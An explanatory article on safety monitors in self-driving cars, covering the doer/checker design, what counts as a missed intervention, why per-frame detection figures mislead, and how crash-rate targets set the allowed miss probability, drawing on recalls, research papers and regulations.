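# Low false-negative requirements for the safety monitor of a self-driving car

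## The driving system and the monitor that watches it

A safety monitor in a self-driving car is a separate system that watches the main driving software and brakes, or takes over in some other way, when that software is about to cause a crash. Its most dangerous error is a false negative, which means that it fails to act, or acts too late, when the car is heading for a crash. A monitor that produces many false negatives adds little safety, even if it works well the rest of the time, so designers aim for a very low false-negative rate.

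Self-driving cars already carry the public. Waymo, the largest American operator of robotaxis (self-driving taxis), had covered more than 271 million miles by June 2026, while Tesla's much younger service had covered 3.3 million, according to Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo, el robotaxi de Elon Musk frena a tiempo* (2026).

### What the primary system does

The main driving software, or primary system, repeats a loop many times a second. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, a statement by Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox that CleanTechnica published, divides the work into five functions: localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Localisation establishes where the car is; Waymo does this by matching live sensor data against a detailed map it made beforehand. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) into a list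 of nearby objects, each with a position, size and speed. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Much of this software is machine-learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Some newer designs, called end-to-end, combine most of the five functions in one large learned model.

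A company designs all of this for particular roads, speeds and weather. Those conditions make up the car's operating domain, and the company does not promise that the car can drive itself outside it.

### How it fails

Some failures are easy to notice. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and investigators had not yet found the cause when Reuters (2026) reported the incident, but it was obvious that something was wrong. Similarly, when a computer inside the car stops or a sensor breaks, data stop arriving or a regular "still alive" signal goes missing, which a fairly simple circuit can detect.

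Carmakers have standard ways of handling such faults. Waymo keeps a second computer running in the background to bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails. Fox News reports that in Waymo's newest design, either of two computing systems can run the full workload and take over from the other. Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, describes fault detectors on individual components in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). When one of them detects a fault, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, the industry's term for an automatic move into a safe state.

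Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends on where it stops. The Republic reports that some passengers in Wuhan were afraid to get out of their taxi because it had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

The failures that are harder to detect look like normal driving, with every computer running, every sensor delivering data, and the car moving smoothly towards a crash. Some start with perception errors, which *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) traces to noisy sensor data, software bugs, hardware upsets from cosmic radiation, and gaps in training data. The system may miss an object, detect a "ghost" object that does not exist, or get a real object's position or speed wrong. Even a position error of about one metre, roughly half a lane's width, can make a pedestrian in the road appear to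 be on the pavement, and a speed error of about three metres per second is enough to confuse a moving pedestrian with a stationary one.

(Perception engineers call a missing object a "false negative" too. That is an error of the primary system. The false negatives that matter here are the monitor's.)

The plan can also be wrong when perception works. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall documents describing cars that may slow, but not stop, after detecting a lane that could be impassable. So the software had detected the hazard and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, records a subtler error, in which a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before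 the bus had retracted its stop arm. A correct car would also slow for the bus and then move on, but a few seconds later.

A car can also drive out of its operating domain without any part of the software detecting it. Freeway roadworks may be an example. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could let cars enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). The domain's boundary can move too. As an interim response to the flooding problem, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026), which in effect shrank the domain.

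A spare computer running the same software doesn't protect against these quiet failures, because it will produce the same wrong plan. Catching them requires a system that senses the road and checks the plan against it.

### The doer and the checker

Engineers call this arrangement control-and-monitor, or doer/checker. The primary system drives the car, and the monitor checks that system and can overrule it. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph and a trailer stands across its lane, but perception has left the trailer off its list of objects. The primary system therefore plans to continue straight ahead.

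The monitor first does its own sensing. Buerkle and colleagues point out that the usual methods for checking a plan depend on a perception system for their input. If the monitor used the primary system's list of objects, it would also miss the trailer and would approve the plan.

Their own remedy is a monitor that checks the primary system independently and needs little processing. It divides the ground around the car into a grid and uses raw lidar points to estimate, for each cell, the probability P that something occupies it. Then it lays the primary system's objects over the grid, each slightly enlarged to allow for noise. A cell covered by one of those objects gets a conflict score of zero, since the primary system has accounted for whatever is there. Any other cell gets a score of P. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the monitor flags an overlooked object. The trailer would fill a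 row of cells that no listed object covers. The monitor also checks for listed objects that move in physically implausible ways, such as a car that appears to accelerate faster than any car can.

The monitor next checks the planned path by moving the car's outline along it and computing whether the car would touch anything or come too close to stop. It has little time to do this. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop, plus another 5 if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. An alarm that comes when the trailer is 15 metres away is correct but too late for the car to stop.

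The monitor then decides whether to act by comparing the estimated danger with a threshold. The estimate is never exact because of sensor noise, so wherever the engineers set the threshold, the monitor will sometimes act when it should not and sometimes fail to act when it should.

If the danger is high enough, the monitor triggers a fallback manoeuvre, often emergency braking or a controlled stop, though gentler options exist. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a research system in which the car can switch to a simpler way of perceiving the road and keep driving. One of their monitors compares several learned perception models and drops any model that disagrees too much with the rest. Another looks for objects unlike anything in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a perception method with no learned parts. This method groups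 lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If that is not enough, the car can still make an emergency stop.

### Why the monitor is simpler

Engineers mostly try to make the monitor less capable than the system it watches, partly because of hardware. Buerkle and colleagues note that a second full perception system would need powerful processors, and that it is hard to show that such processors meet ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. A lightweight monitor can run on chips already certified to that standard.

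The more important reason is that a monitor of the same kind as the driving system would be hard to trust. Aslam and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a learned perception system, because nobody can say pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like. A learned monitor would have the same problem, and its builders would need some further argument for believing it. The monitor's job can be narrower, however. The primary system must find a good way through traffic, while the monitor only has to check whether the planned trajectory will hit something in the next few seconds. Fixed geometric rules can do much of this checking, and engineers can inspect and test such rules far more thoroughly than a large learned model.

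Buerkle and colleagues state that a monitor less complex than the primary system can detect only a subset of that system's perception errors. The recalls above suggest a further limit. A monitor that checks only for obstacles in the path would not stop the car from driving past a school bus with its stop arm out, because nothing is in the way.

### Monitors in today's cars

Zoox's design is the closest to the textbook arrangement. Its extra layer of collision checking uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the primary system's planned trajectory is safe, and intervenes if it is not. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a power of veto. However, the checker is only relatively simple, since it is not purely rule-based. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a collision avoidance system that runs parallel to the main AI and combines "geometric,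 interpretable algorithms" with deep learning, under tight limits on computing power.

Waymo says its cars have several backups, including independent collision avoidance systems that monitor the road ahead and behind for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. These systems can slow or stop the car in the rare event that the primary system does not respond. Waymo's description mentions no check of the planned trajectory, so its backup may work more like an ordinary car's automatic emergency braking, which reacts to what is in front of the car.

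The chipmaker Nvidia supplies the driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to Nvidia, an end-to-end learned model does the core driving, and a "classical" stack (a conventional chain of perception and planning software) runs beside it as a guardrail. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, adds that the second stack duplicates sensing, planning and execution. It is less clear what makes the car switch between them. At the CES technology show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to the simpler system when confidence is low, TechInformed reports. If the switch relied on the learned model's own confidence, it would not catch a wrong plan in which the model had high confidence. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also lists independent safety checks beside the model,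 but does not explain how they work.

These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes figures on how often the monitor fails to prevent a crash. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* points out that Zoox's published safety framework rests on the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

How much a monitor failure matters depends on who else can catch it. In the CLA, that is the driver. Nvidia sells the system as enhanced Level 2, on the industry's automation scale of 0 to 5, so a human must supervise at all times and stays legally responsible. Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, told Quartz that the message to the driver of a Level 2 car is, in effect, "you cannot trust me". Motional's passenger service in Las Vegas also runs under supervision, though the company planned to go driverless in 2026.

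Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human driver within their operating domain. Zoox's robotaxis and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox's remote staff can suggest a different route to a car that asks for help, but they never drive it. Since January 2026, Tesla has offered a limited number of rides in Austin without the human employee it calls a "safety monitor" on board. When nobody can take over, the automatic monitor may be the last thing that can prevent a crash.

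### The four outcomes

At any moment, the car either would or would not crash without help, and the monitor either does or does not intervene effectively, which gives four possible outcomes. An occasion when the car would crash unless the monitor intervened is called a demand.

| | The monitor prevents the crash, or intervenes without cause | The monitor stays quiet, or fails to prevent the crash |
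|---|---|---|
| **The car would crash without help (a demand)** | Needed and successful | Needed and missed: a *miss* |
| **The car would not crash** | Unneeded alarm: a *false alarm* | Quiet and safe |

In nearly all driving, the primary system copes and the monitor doesn't need to intervene. A false alarm may jolt the passengers or force a car behind to brake hard. A miss means a crash, whether the monitor raised no alarm or raised it too late.

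The two outcomes on the left are hard to tell apart because a passenger experiences both as sudden braking with no collision. To distinguish them, an engineer has to work out what the car would have done if the monitor had not intervened.

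## What counts as a missed intervention

An engineer can find out what a car would have done without its monitor by running the same drive twice in a simulator. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli did this with a learned driving system in a simulated city in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They first let the system drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded its every action. Then they replayed each recording with a lidar-based monitor that could apply the brakes. A crash in the first run counts as a demand on the monitor, and the replay shows whether the monitor would have prevented it.

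### Demand, miss and coverage

A demand is an episode in which the car would crash unless the monitor intervened. A car that heads towards a stopped lorry for three seconds faces one demand, even if the monitor checks the road thirty times while it approaches. The demand ends with either a prevented crash or a miss.

The miss probability is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened. In the usual notation, P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B:

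- miss probability = P(the monitor fails to prevent the crash | a demand arises)
- coverage = P(the monitor prevents the crash | a demand arises) = 1 − miss probability

Terrosi and colleagues estimate coverage by dividing the number of crashes the monitor prevented by the number the driving system would have caused alone. With the least trained of their five driving systems, in ordinary traffic, coverage was 0.76, so the miss probability was 0.24. That system was a terrible driver, and on its own it crashed 0.95 times per kilometre. Multiplying the two figures gives the crash rate with the monitor switched on:

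crash rate = demand rate × miss probability = 0.95 × 0.24 ≈ 0.23 per kilometre

(This leaves out crashes that the monitor itself causes, for example by braking so hard that the vehicle behind runs into the car. The simulation left them out too.)

The condition "given a demand" matters because demands are rare in any roadworthy car. A monitor that never intervened would be right at almost every moment of an ordinary drive, yet its miss probability would be 1. For the same reason, a low crash rate while the monitor is quiet is little evidence that the monitor works, since a good car with a useless monitor would also have one.

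Reliability engineers call the miss probability the "probability of failure on demand". Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe it as the chance of failure on a randomly selected demand. It is therefore an average over the demands the car meets, so it changes with the mix of demands. The monitor's coverage in the simulated city ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the driving system and the traffic.

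### What a success requires

To prevent a crash, the monitor has to recognise the hazard, recognise it in time, and trigger a fallback manoeuvre that works. Coverage is therefore the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, coverage is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. The miss probability is about 3%, three times the probability of failing at the recognition step alone.

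A monitor can detect an object and still miss the hazard, for example by judging a crossing car to be further away than it is. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups speed and distance errors that make an unsafe scene look safe with undetected objects, since either can keep a car from braking when it should.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle. If braking starts 0.3 seconds after the alarm, the car covers 4.2 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes v²/2a = 13.9²/14, or 13.8 metres, so the car needs about 18 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.3 seconds, so the alarm has to come at least 1.3 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle.

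If the alarm comes 1.0 seconds before the crash, the obstacle is 13.9 metres away. The car travels 4.2 metres during the delay, which leaves 9.7 metres for braking. The speed at impact is √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 9.7), about 7.5 metres per second, or 27 km/h. A log of alarms would record a correct detection one second before the crash, but it is a miss by the definition above.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) reports a similar case from a comparison of several monitors on recorded simulations of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. One monitor relied on time to collision, roughly the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. At a simulated intersection, it flagged all 99 crashes in the test set but gave only 1.1 seconds' warning. In the braking example above, a car with that much warning would still hit the obstacle at about 22 km/h. The paper's own learned monitor flagged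 98 of the 99 crashes, with a median warning of 2.8 seconds. It would probably prevent more crashes despite detecting one fewer, but the test cannot confirm this because the monitors ran on recordings and could not brake the car.

Whether an alarm is in time also depends on the fallback manoeuvre. On snow that allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs about 52 metres to stop, so an alarm at 30 metres that would be in time on a dry road counts as a miss. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured a similar dependence for simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulation at intervals during each task, then restarted it many times from each saved state to try different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a point from which carrying on would have succeeded at least half the time. When a scripted recovery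 move was also available, the number rose to 34. In some other conditions, the same recovery move made the results worse.

A car's response to a hazard can affect safety more than its detection of the hazard. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) separates failed perception, late detection, and failure to respond properly to a hazard that the car detected correctly and on time. In that model, safety depended mostly on the response, including the monitors, because perception rarely failed. The model used assigned failure rates rather than measured ones, so the result still needs to be checked in a real car.

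### Figures that resemble the miss probability

Several published figures look like a miss probability or a coverage and measure something else.

The most confusing term is "diagnostic coverage", from the functional safety standard ISO 26262. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces the standard's definition, which is the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. If a processor fails 100 times in a billion hours and its diagnostic coverage is 99%, one of those failures gets past the safety mechanisms. But when working hardware runs software that overlooks a trailer, there is no hardware failure to detect, so a car's hardware can have 99% diagnostic coverage even if its monitor misses every case like this.

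Recall is the share of labelled objects in a dataset that a detector finds. It counts a pedestrian on a distant pavement the same as one in the car's lane, and it depends on which images are chosen. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) reports an undetected pedestrian in risky conditions in 34.0% of test frames picked at random and in 98.5% of those picked by estimated risk. Neither set is a sample of the situations on the road that would require the monitor to intervene.

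Recall can also measure the monitor's alarms frame by frame. Cheng and colleagues label a frame unsafe if a crash follows within three seconds. The time-to-collision monitor that flagged every intersection crash raised an alarm on only 35% of the unsafe frames. In their highway tests, a monitor built on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, counted as detecting 3 of 25 crashes, but all its alarms fell on safe frames, so its frame recall was zero. Neither crash recall nor frame recall shows how many crashes a monitor would have prevented.

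*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It requires that P(warning | unsafe) be at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.02. "Unsafe" means that a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car, would drop below a chosen limit if nobody took corrective action. The probability is rightly conditioned on the situation being unsafe, and "unsafe", like the definition of a demand, refers to what would happen without help. But the requirement counts a warning as a success even if the car still crashes. That makes sense for the paper's main example, a system that alerts a human driver, who must then act. For a monitor that must stop the car itself, engineers would have to add the other two steps, or the alarm that ended in a 27 km/h crash would count as a success.

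### Why per-frame figures mislead

Multiplying per-frame miss rates gives the probability of a longer miss only if failures are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the monitor's detector processes ten frames a second and misses an obstacle in 10% of them. To miss the obstacle for a whole second, it must fail in ten consecutive frames. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

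Now suppose that the detector detects every pedestrian in every frame except those in dark clothing at night, whom it never detects, and that these make up 10% of the pedestrians in the test. The per-frame miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now also 10%, a billion times higher than if the failures were independent. Real detectors fall between these two cases, with some failures that come and go and some that persist. If persistent causes account for nearly all failures, the chance of missing all ten frames is nearly 10%, and if they account for half, it is still about 5%.

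*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through a realistic case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that runs at ten frames a second. The detector is part of the primary system, but the arithmetic would be the same for a monitor. A tracker, which remembers objects from one frame to the next, drops the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive failures to detect it. After that, in the worst case, about half a second without braking, or five more frames, makes a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 failures, in an approach that lasts at most 55 frames.

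The detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of test frames. The researchers raised this figure to allow for sampling error, treated crowded scenes separately, and calculated the binomial probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. This gave an upper bound of about one in 10,000 approaches, so the per-frame miss rate is fairly harmless, provided that the frames are independent.

Salay and colleagues openly state this assumption and consider it appropriate for typical cars, but if the vehicle ahead is unusual, a detector that fails once will probably keep failing. Suppose the detector always misses one stopped vehicle in a thousand. The chance of missing enough frames for a crash is then at least one in a thousand, ten times the calculated bound. Improving the detector's performance on other vehicles would not bring the chance below that level.

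How long a perception failure lasts matters more than the share of frames in which an object is missed. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, fed the Apollo driving software a simulated road on which objects disappeared from view for varying periods. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. Making that vehicle visible in a larger share of frames reduced collisions only until the share reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in visibility had a much stronger effect, and the car often coped with poor visibility as long as each gap was short.

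Brief losses of tracking can do serious harm. When a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object after each loss and could not work out how fast they were moving. As the chance of losing track approached one half, the car stopped braking for the pedestrian. The detector saw the pedestrian in every frame, so per-frame figures would not have revealed the problem.

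### Hard cases

The definition of a miss is strict, and some cases test it.

A crash that the monitor makes milder still counts as a missed intervention, because the crash happened. The car in the braking example slows from 50 km/h to 27 km/h before it hits the obstacle, which leaves it with less than a third of its original energy and could decide whether a pedestrian lives. Terrosi and colleagues leave severity for later work, though they note that hitting a fence at 10 km/h is a lesser failure than hitting a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. The safety argument in *The missing link* allows a separate calculation for each level of severity, and a monitor's miss probability can be split the same way. The late alarm in the braking example would then be a miss for "any crash" and a success for "a crash above 30 km/h". Engineers need to choose the levels before the test, because afterwards it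 is too easy to find a level at which the monitor did well.

No monitor could prevent certain crashes, such as one where a child runs out five metres in front of the car. An estimate of how often the car will crash still has to count these as misses, because multiplying the demand rate by the miss probability gives the true crash rate only if the count includes every crash the primary system would have had. In the robot-arm experiments, 32 of the 66 failures contained no point from which either response had an even chance of success, so including such cases puts a low ceiling on what any monitor can achieve. An engineer who only wants to compare two monitors can leave them out.

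A monitor can also prevent a crash by accident. For example, it might brake for a shadow and delay the car just enough to avoid a collision with a speeding van at the next junction. Terrosi and colleagues avoided giving credit for such luck by disabling the brakes until two seconds before the recorded crash and counting any earlier alert as a false alarm. Their car never went faster than 50 km/h, so two seconds was enough. But the rule penalizes a monitor that spots a real danger early. The learned monitor in *EvoEye* gave a median warning of 4.2 seconds on the highway, and the two-second rule would count an alert that early as a false alarm, even if the monitor kept warning and went on to prevent the crash. The rules of a test must therefore specify how early an alarm can come and still count.

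Weast (2020), who works at Intel, argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident such as a crash. Weast asks whether a sensor has failed if it does not see an object a mile away, or if it identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60. Neither example is a miss under the definition used here, because neither involves a demand. Similarly, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats an undetected car as hazardous only inside a marked region of interest.

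Such a region cannot have a fixed size, though. With the same brakes and the same delay, a car needs 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 63 metres from 100 km/h. If an obstacle 40 metres ahead has not yet been detected, the slower car still has more than a second and a half to detect it before it must brake, while the faster car can no longer stop in time.

### The property and the event

No monitor can directly observe that a car is about to crash. It can only check something its sensors measure, such as whether part of the planned path is occupied. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish the property a monitor checks from the event that property is supposed to indicate.

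On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, lost speed and stalled at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. It rolled to extreme angles in both directions and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured. During the upset, the main cockpit displays went blank, for two to three seconds by the captain's account, leaving the pilots with only their standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

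The US National Transportation Safety Board explained the cause in *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter to the aviation regulator. The computers that drove the displays contained a check for unreliable data. If the aircraft's roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, a computer would reset and test itself for several seconds. Such a reading was thought to be probably wrong, but Flight 903 really was rolling that fast.

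According to Littlewood and Rushby, this monitor was meant to detect malfunctions of an avionics bus, a data link between the aircraft's electronic systems. It checked whether the data were physically plausible. An airliner does not roll at 40 degrees per second in normal flight, so such a reading is a reasonable sign of a fault then, but not in a stall. Littlewood and Rushby call the monitor's action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because the monitor did exactly what its specification required, but the specification didn't account for stalls. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent the reset during an upset.

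Flight 903 involved a false alarm, but monitoring the wrong property can also contribute to misses. Littlewood and Rushby discuss an Airbus A340 on which the tanks feeding the engines ran low while other tanks held plenty of fuel, because the computers managing the fuel had malfunctioned. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Both had failed, but the warning computer did not detect this. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

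The same gap exists on the road. A monitor that checks for objects in the planned path may brake for a drifting plastic bag and stay quiet as the car approaches an open trench, and in both cases it will have worked as specified. The miss probability therefore has two parts:

miss probability = P(the property gives no timely sign of danger | demand) + P(the property gives a timely sign, but the monitor still fails to prevent the crash | demand)

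If the property a monitor checks gives a timely sign of the event in 95% of demands, the miss probability cannot be lower than 5%. This is true even of a monitor that is "perfect" in the reliability-theory sense, meaning that it has no design fault that could cause a miss as judged against that property. Proving that the software meets its specification can reduce only the misses caused by design faults. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a high probability of perfection from a monitor whose property is a poor indicator of the event. They treat how well a property tracks its event as a matter of measurable reliability rather than perfection, because it varies from one demand to the next.

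## How low the miss rate has to be

A car that seldom needs its monitor can afford a monitor that misses more often. The formula that gave the simulated car's crash rate also sets the requirement for a real one:

accident rate = demand rate × miss probability

Dividing a target accident rate by the demand rate gives the highest miss probability the monitor may have.

### A worked budget

Suppose that the primary system, driving alone, would have a serious crash once every 100,000 miles, and that the car's maker will accept one serious crash per 100 million miles. Then:

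allowed miss probability = (1 / 100,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 1,000

In 100 million miles the car meets 1,000 demands, and the monitor may miss one of them. The demand rate and the target crash rate are both illustrative round numbers, but they have to count the same kind of event. If the target covers only serious crashes, the demands must include only situations that would have ended in one. Otherwise, the parking scrapes that the monitor prevents will make it look better at preventing serious crashes than it is.

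This budget allocates the whole crash target to misses. Burst tyres and needless hard braking by the monitor also cause crashes. If the maker sets aside half the target for those crashes, the allowed miss rate falls to 1 in 2,000.

Changing either input by a factor of ten changes the allowance by the same factor:

| Demand rate | Target: one crash per 10 million miles | One per 100 million miles | One per billion miles |
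|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One per 100,000 miles | 1 in 100 | **1 in 1,000** | 1 in 10,000 |
| One per million miles | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

A monitor cannot make a very bad driving system safe. The worst system in the simulated city crashed 0.95 times per kilometre, so to meet the target of one crash per 100 million miles, its monitor could miss only about 1 crash in 150 million. It actually missed about 1 in 4.

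The demand rate is the rate at which the car meets road hazards multiplied by the fraction of them that the primary system mishandles. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, similarly assume that an accident happens when a road hazard and a system failure coincide. They looked for hazards in drone recordings of German motorways, counting any moment when a car could have hit another within five seconds under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. They found more than 16,000, and the curve they fitted to the durations has a mean of about four seconds. Hazards in this sense are routine. If a car meets one per mile, a demand rate of one per 100,000 miles means that the primary system mishandles one hazard in 100,000.

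For the same reason, a monitor's failure rate can be much higher than the car's accident rate. Popov and colleagues conclude this from a model in which most failures do no harm because they happen when the road is clear. The requirement is still strict. Popov and colleagues cite detection accuracies of 80% to 99% per object for a good learned perception system. If the 99% figure also held per demand, the monitor would miss 1 in 100 demands, ten times the budget in the worked example, though accuracy per object is not a miss probability.

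Improving the primary system seems like an easy way to loosen the requirement on the monitor. If a software update cuts the demand rate tenfold, to one per million miles, the maximum miss probability in the table becomes 1 in 100. If the monitor still misses only 1 in 1,000, the car will have one serious crash per billion miles.

But the update may have fixed mainly the situations that the monitor already handled well. Before the update, there were 1,000 demands and one miss per 100 million miles. If the update removes 900 demands that the monitor would have caught, 100 demands remain, including the one miss. The miss probability has then risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, although the monitor is unchanged and the crash rate is the same. The looser requirement helps only if the miss probability stays the same, which depends on whether engineers can assess the two factors separately.

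### Where the target comes from

Most targets are based on how safely humans drive. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives death rates from the early 2020s of about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. If there is one demand on the monitor per 100,000 miles and every miss is counted as a death, the monitor would need a miss probability of about 1 in 740 to match the US rate and 1 in 1,920 to match the UK rate.

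The national average death rate is a poor benchmark for a particular car. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. National figures also include crashes involving drunk drivers, snowstorms and old cars without modern safety features. A new robotaxi that keeps to city streets in fair weather should have a lower death rate than the average even if it drives no better than a sober human in the same car.

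It is also unclear how much safer than human drivers a self-driving car should be. Koopman and Widen mention an influential argument for deploying the cars once they are 10% safer, and a study that found a fourfold or fivefold improvement perhaps tolerable and a hundredfold one broadly acceptable. Starting from the American death rate, the miss probability would have to be about 1 in 820 for a 10% improvement, 1 in 3,700 for a fivefold one and 1 in 74,000 for a hundredfold one.

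They object mainly to relying on a single total. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. The worked budget could hide a similar pattern. If pedestrians account for one demand in ten, a monitor that misses 1% of those demands and none of the others has an overall miss probability of 1 in 1,000. It meets the budget, although every crash it fails to prevent involves a pedestrian. Engineers can guard against this by setting a separate budget for each group of road users.

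A total can also hide a poor primary system. In another of their hypothetical cases, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. Switching on the automated driver makes each car less safe. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" and suggest that the public might regard a safety claim based on it as a misrepresentation. Since the budget depends only on the product of demand rate and miss probability, a good monitor could make up for a bad automated driver in the same way.

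Regulators have mostly avoided setting numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", defined as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking and left the footnote unchanged.

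The footnote's figure applies to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer still has to work out what it implies for the monitor. The 2022 regulation also contains specific driving tests. In one, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. A car that would hit one such pedestrian in a thousand could still pass that test.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers are largely free to decide how to turn that into a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. The draft relied on a safety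 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept and does not presume that any one method of applying it is better than the others.

The UN's draft Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

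Company targets are scarcer, and Zoox, Waymo and Nvidia give none in the accounts of their monitors. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a target for the whole car in the paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They took the death rate with human drivers to be one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect self-driving cars to cut it a thousandfold, to one per billion hours.

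The required miss rate depends heavily on which of these figures is used. The table below converts them to miles at an average speed of 30 mph and applies each to a car with one demand per 100,000 miles. The first row uses Popov and colleagues' figure for human drivers, one severe accident per 100,000 hours. The last column counts every miss as one of the events in the first column, so it is strict for the rows about deaths.

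| Target | Miles per event | Allowed miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents, human level | 3 million | 1 in 30 |
| Deaths, US average | 74 million | 1 in 740 |
| Serious crashes, worked budget | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths, UK average | 192 million | 1 in 1,920 |
| Deaths, EU indicative figure | 300 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| Deaths, Mobileye's 2017 proposal | 30 billion | 1 in 300,000 |

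The strictest requirement is 10,000 times as strict as the loosest, for the same car on the same roads. Part of the gap arises because some requirements limit severe accidents and others limit deaths, and most severe accidents kill nobody. If one miss in ten caused a death, the EU figure would allow a miss probability of 1 in 300.

### What the standards put numbers on

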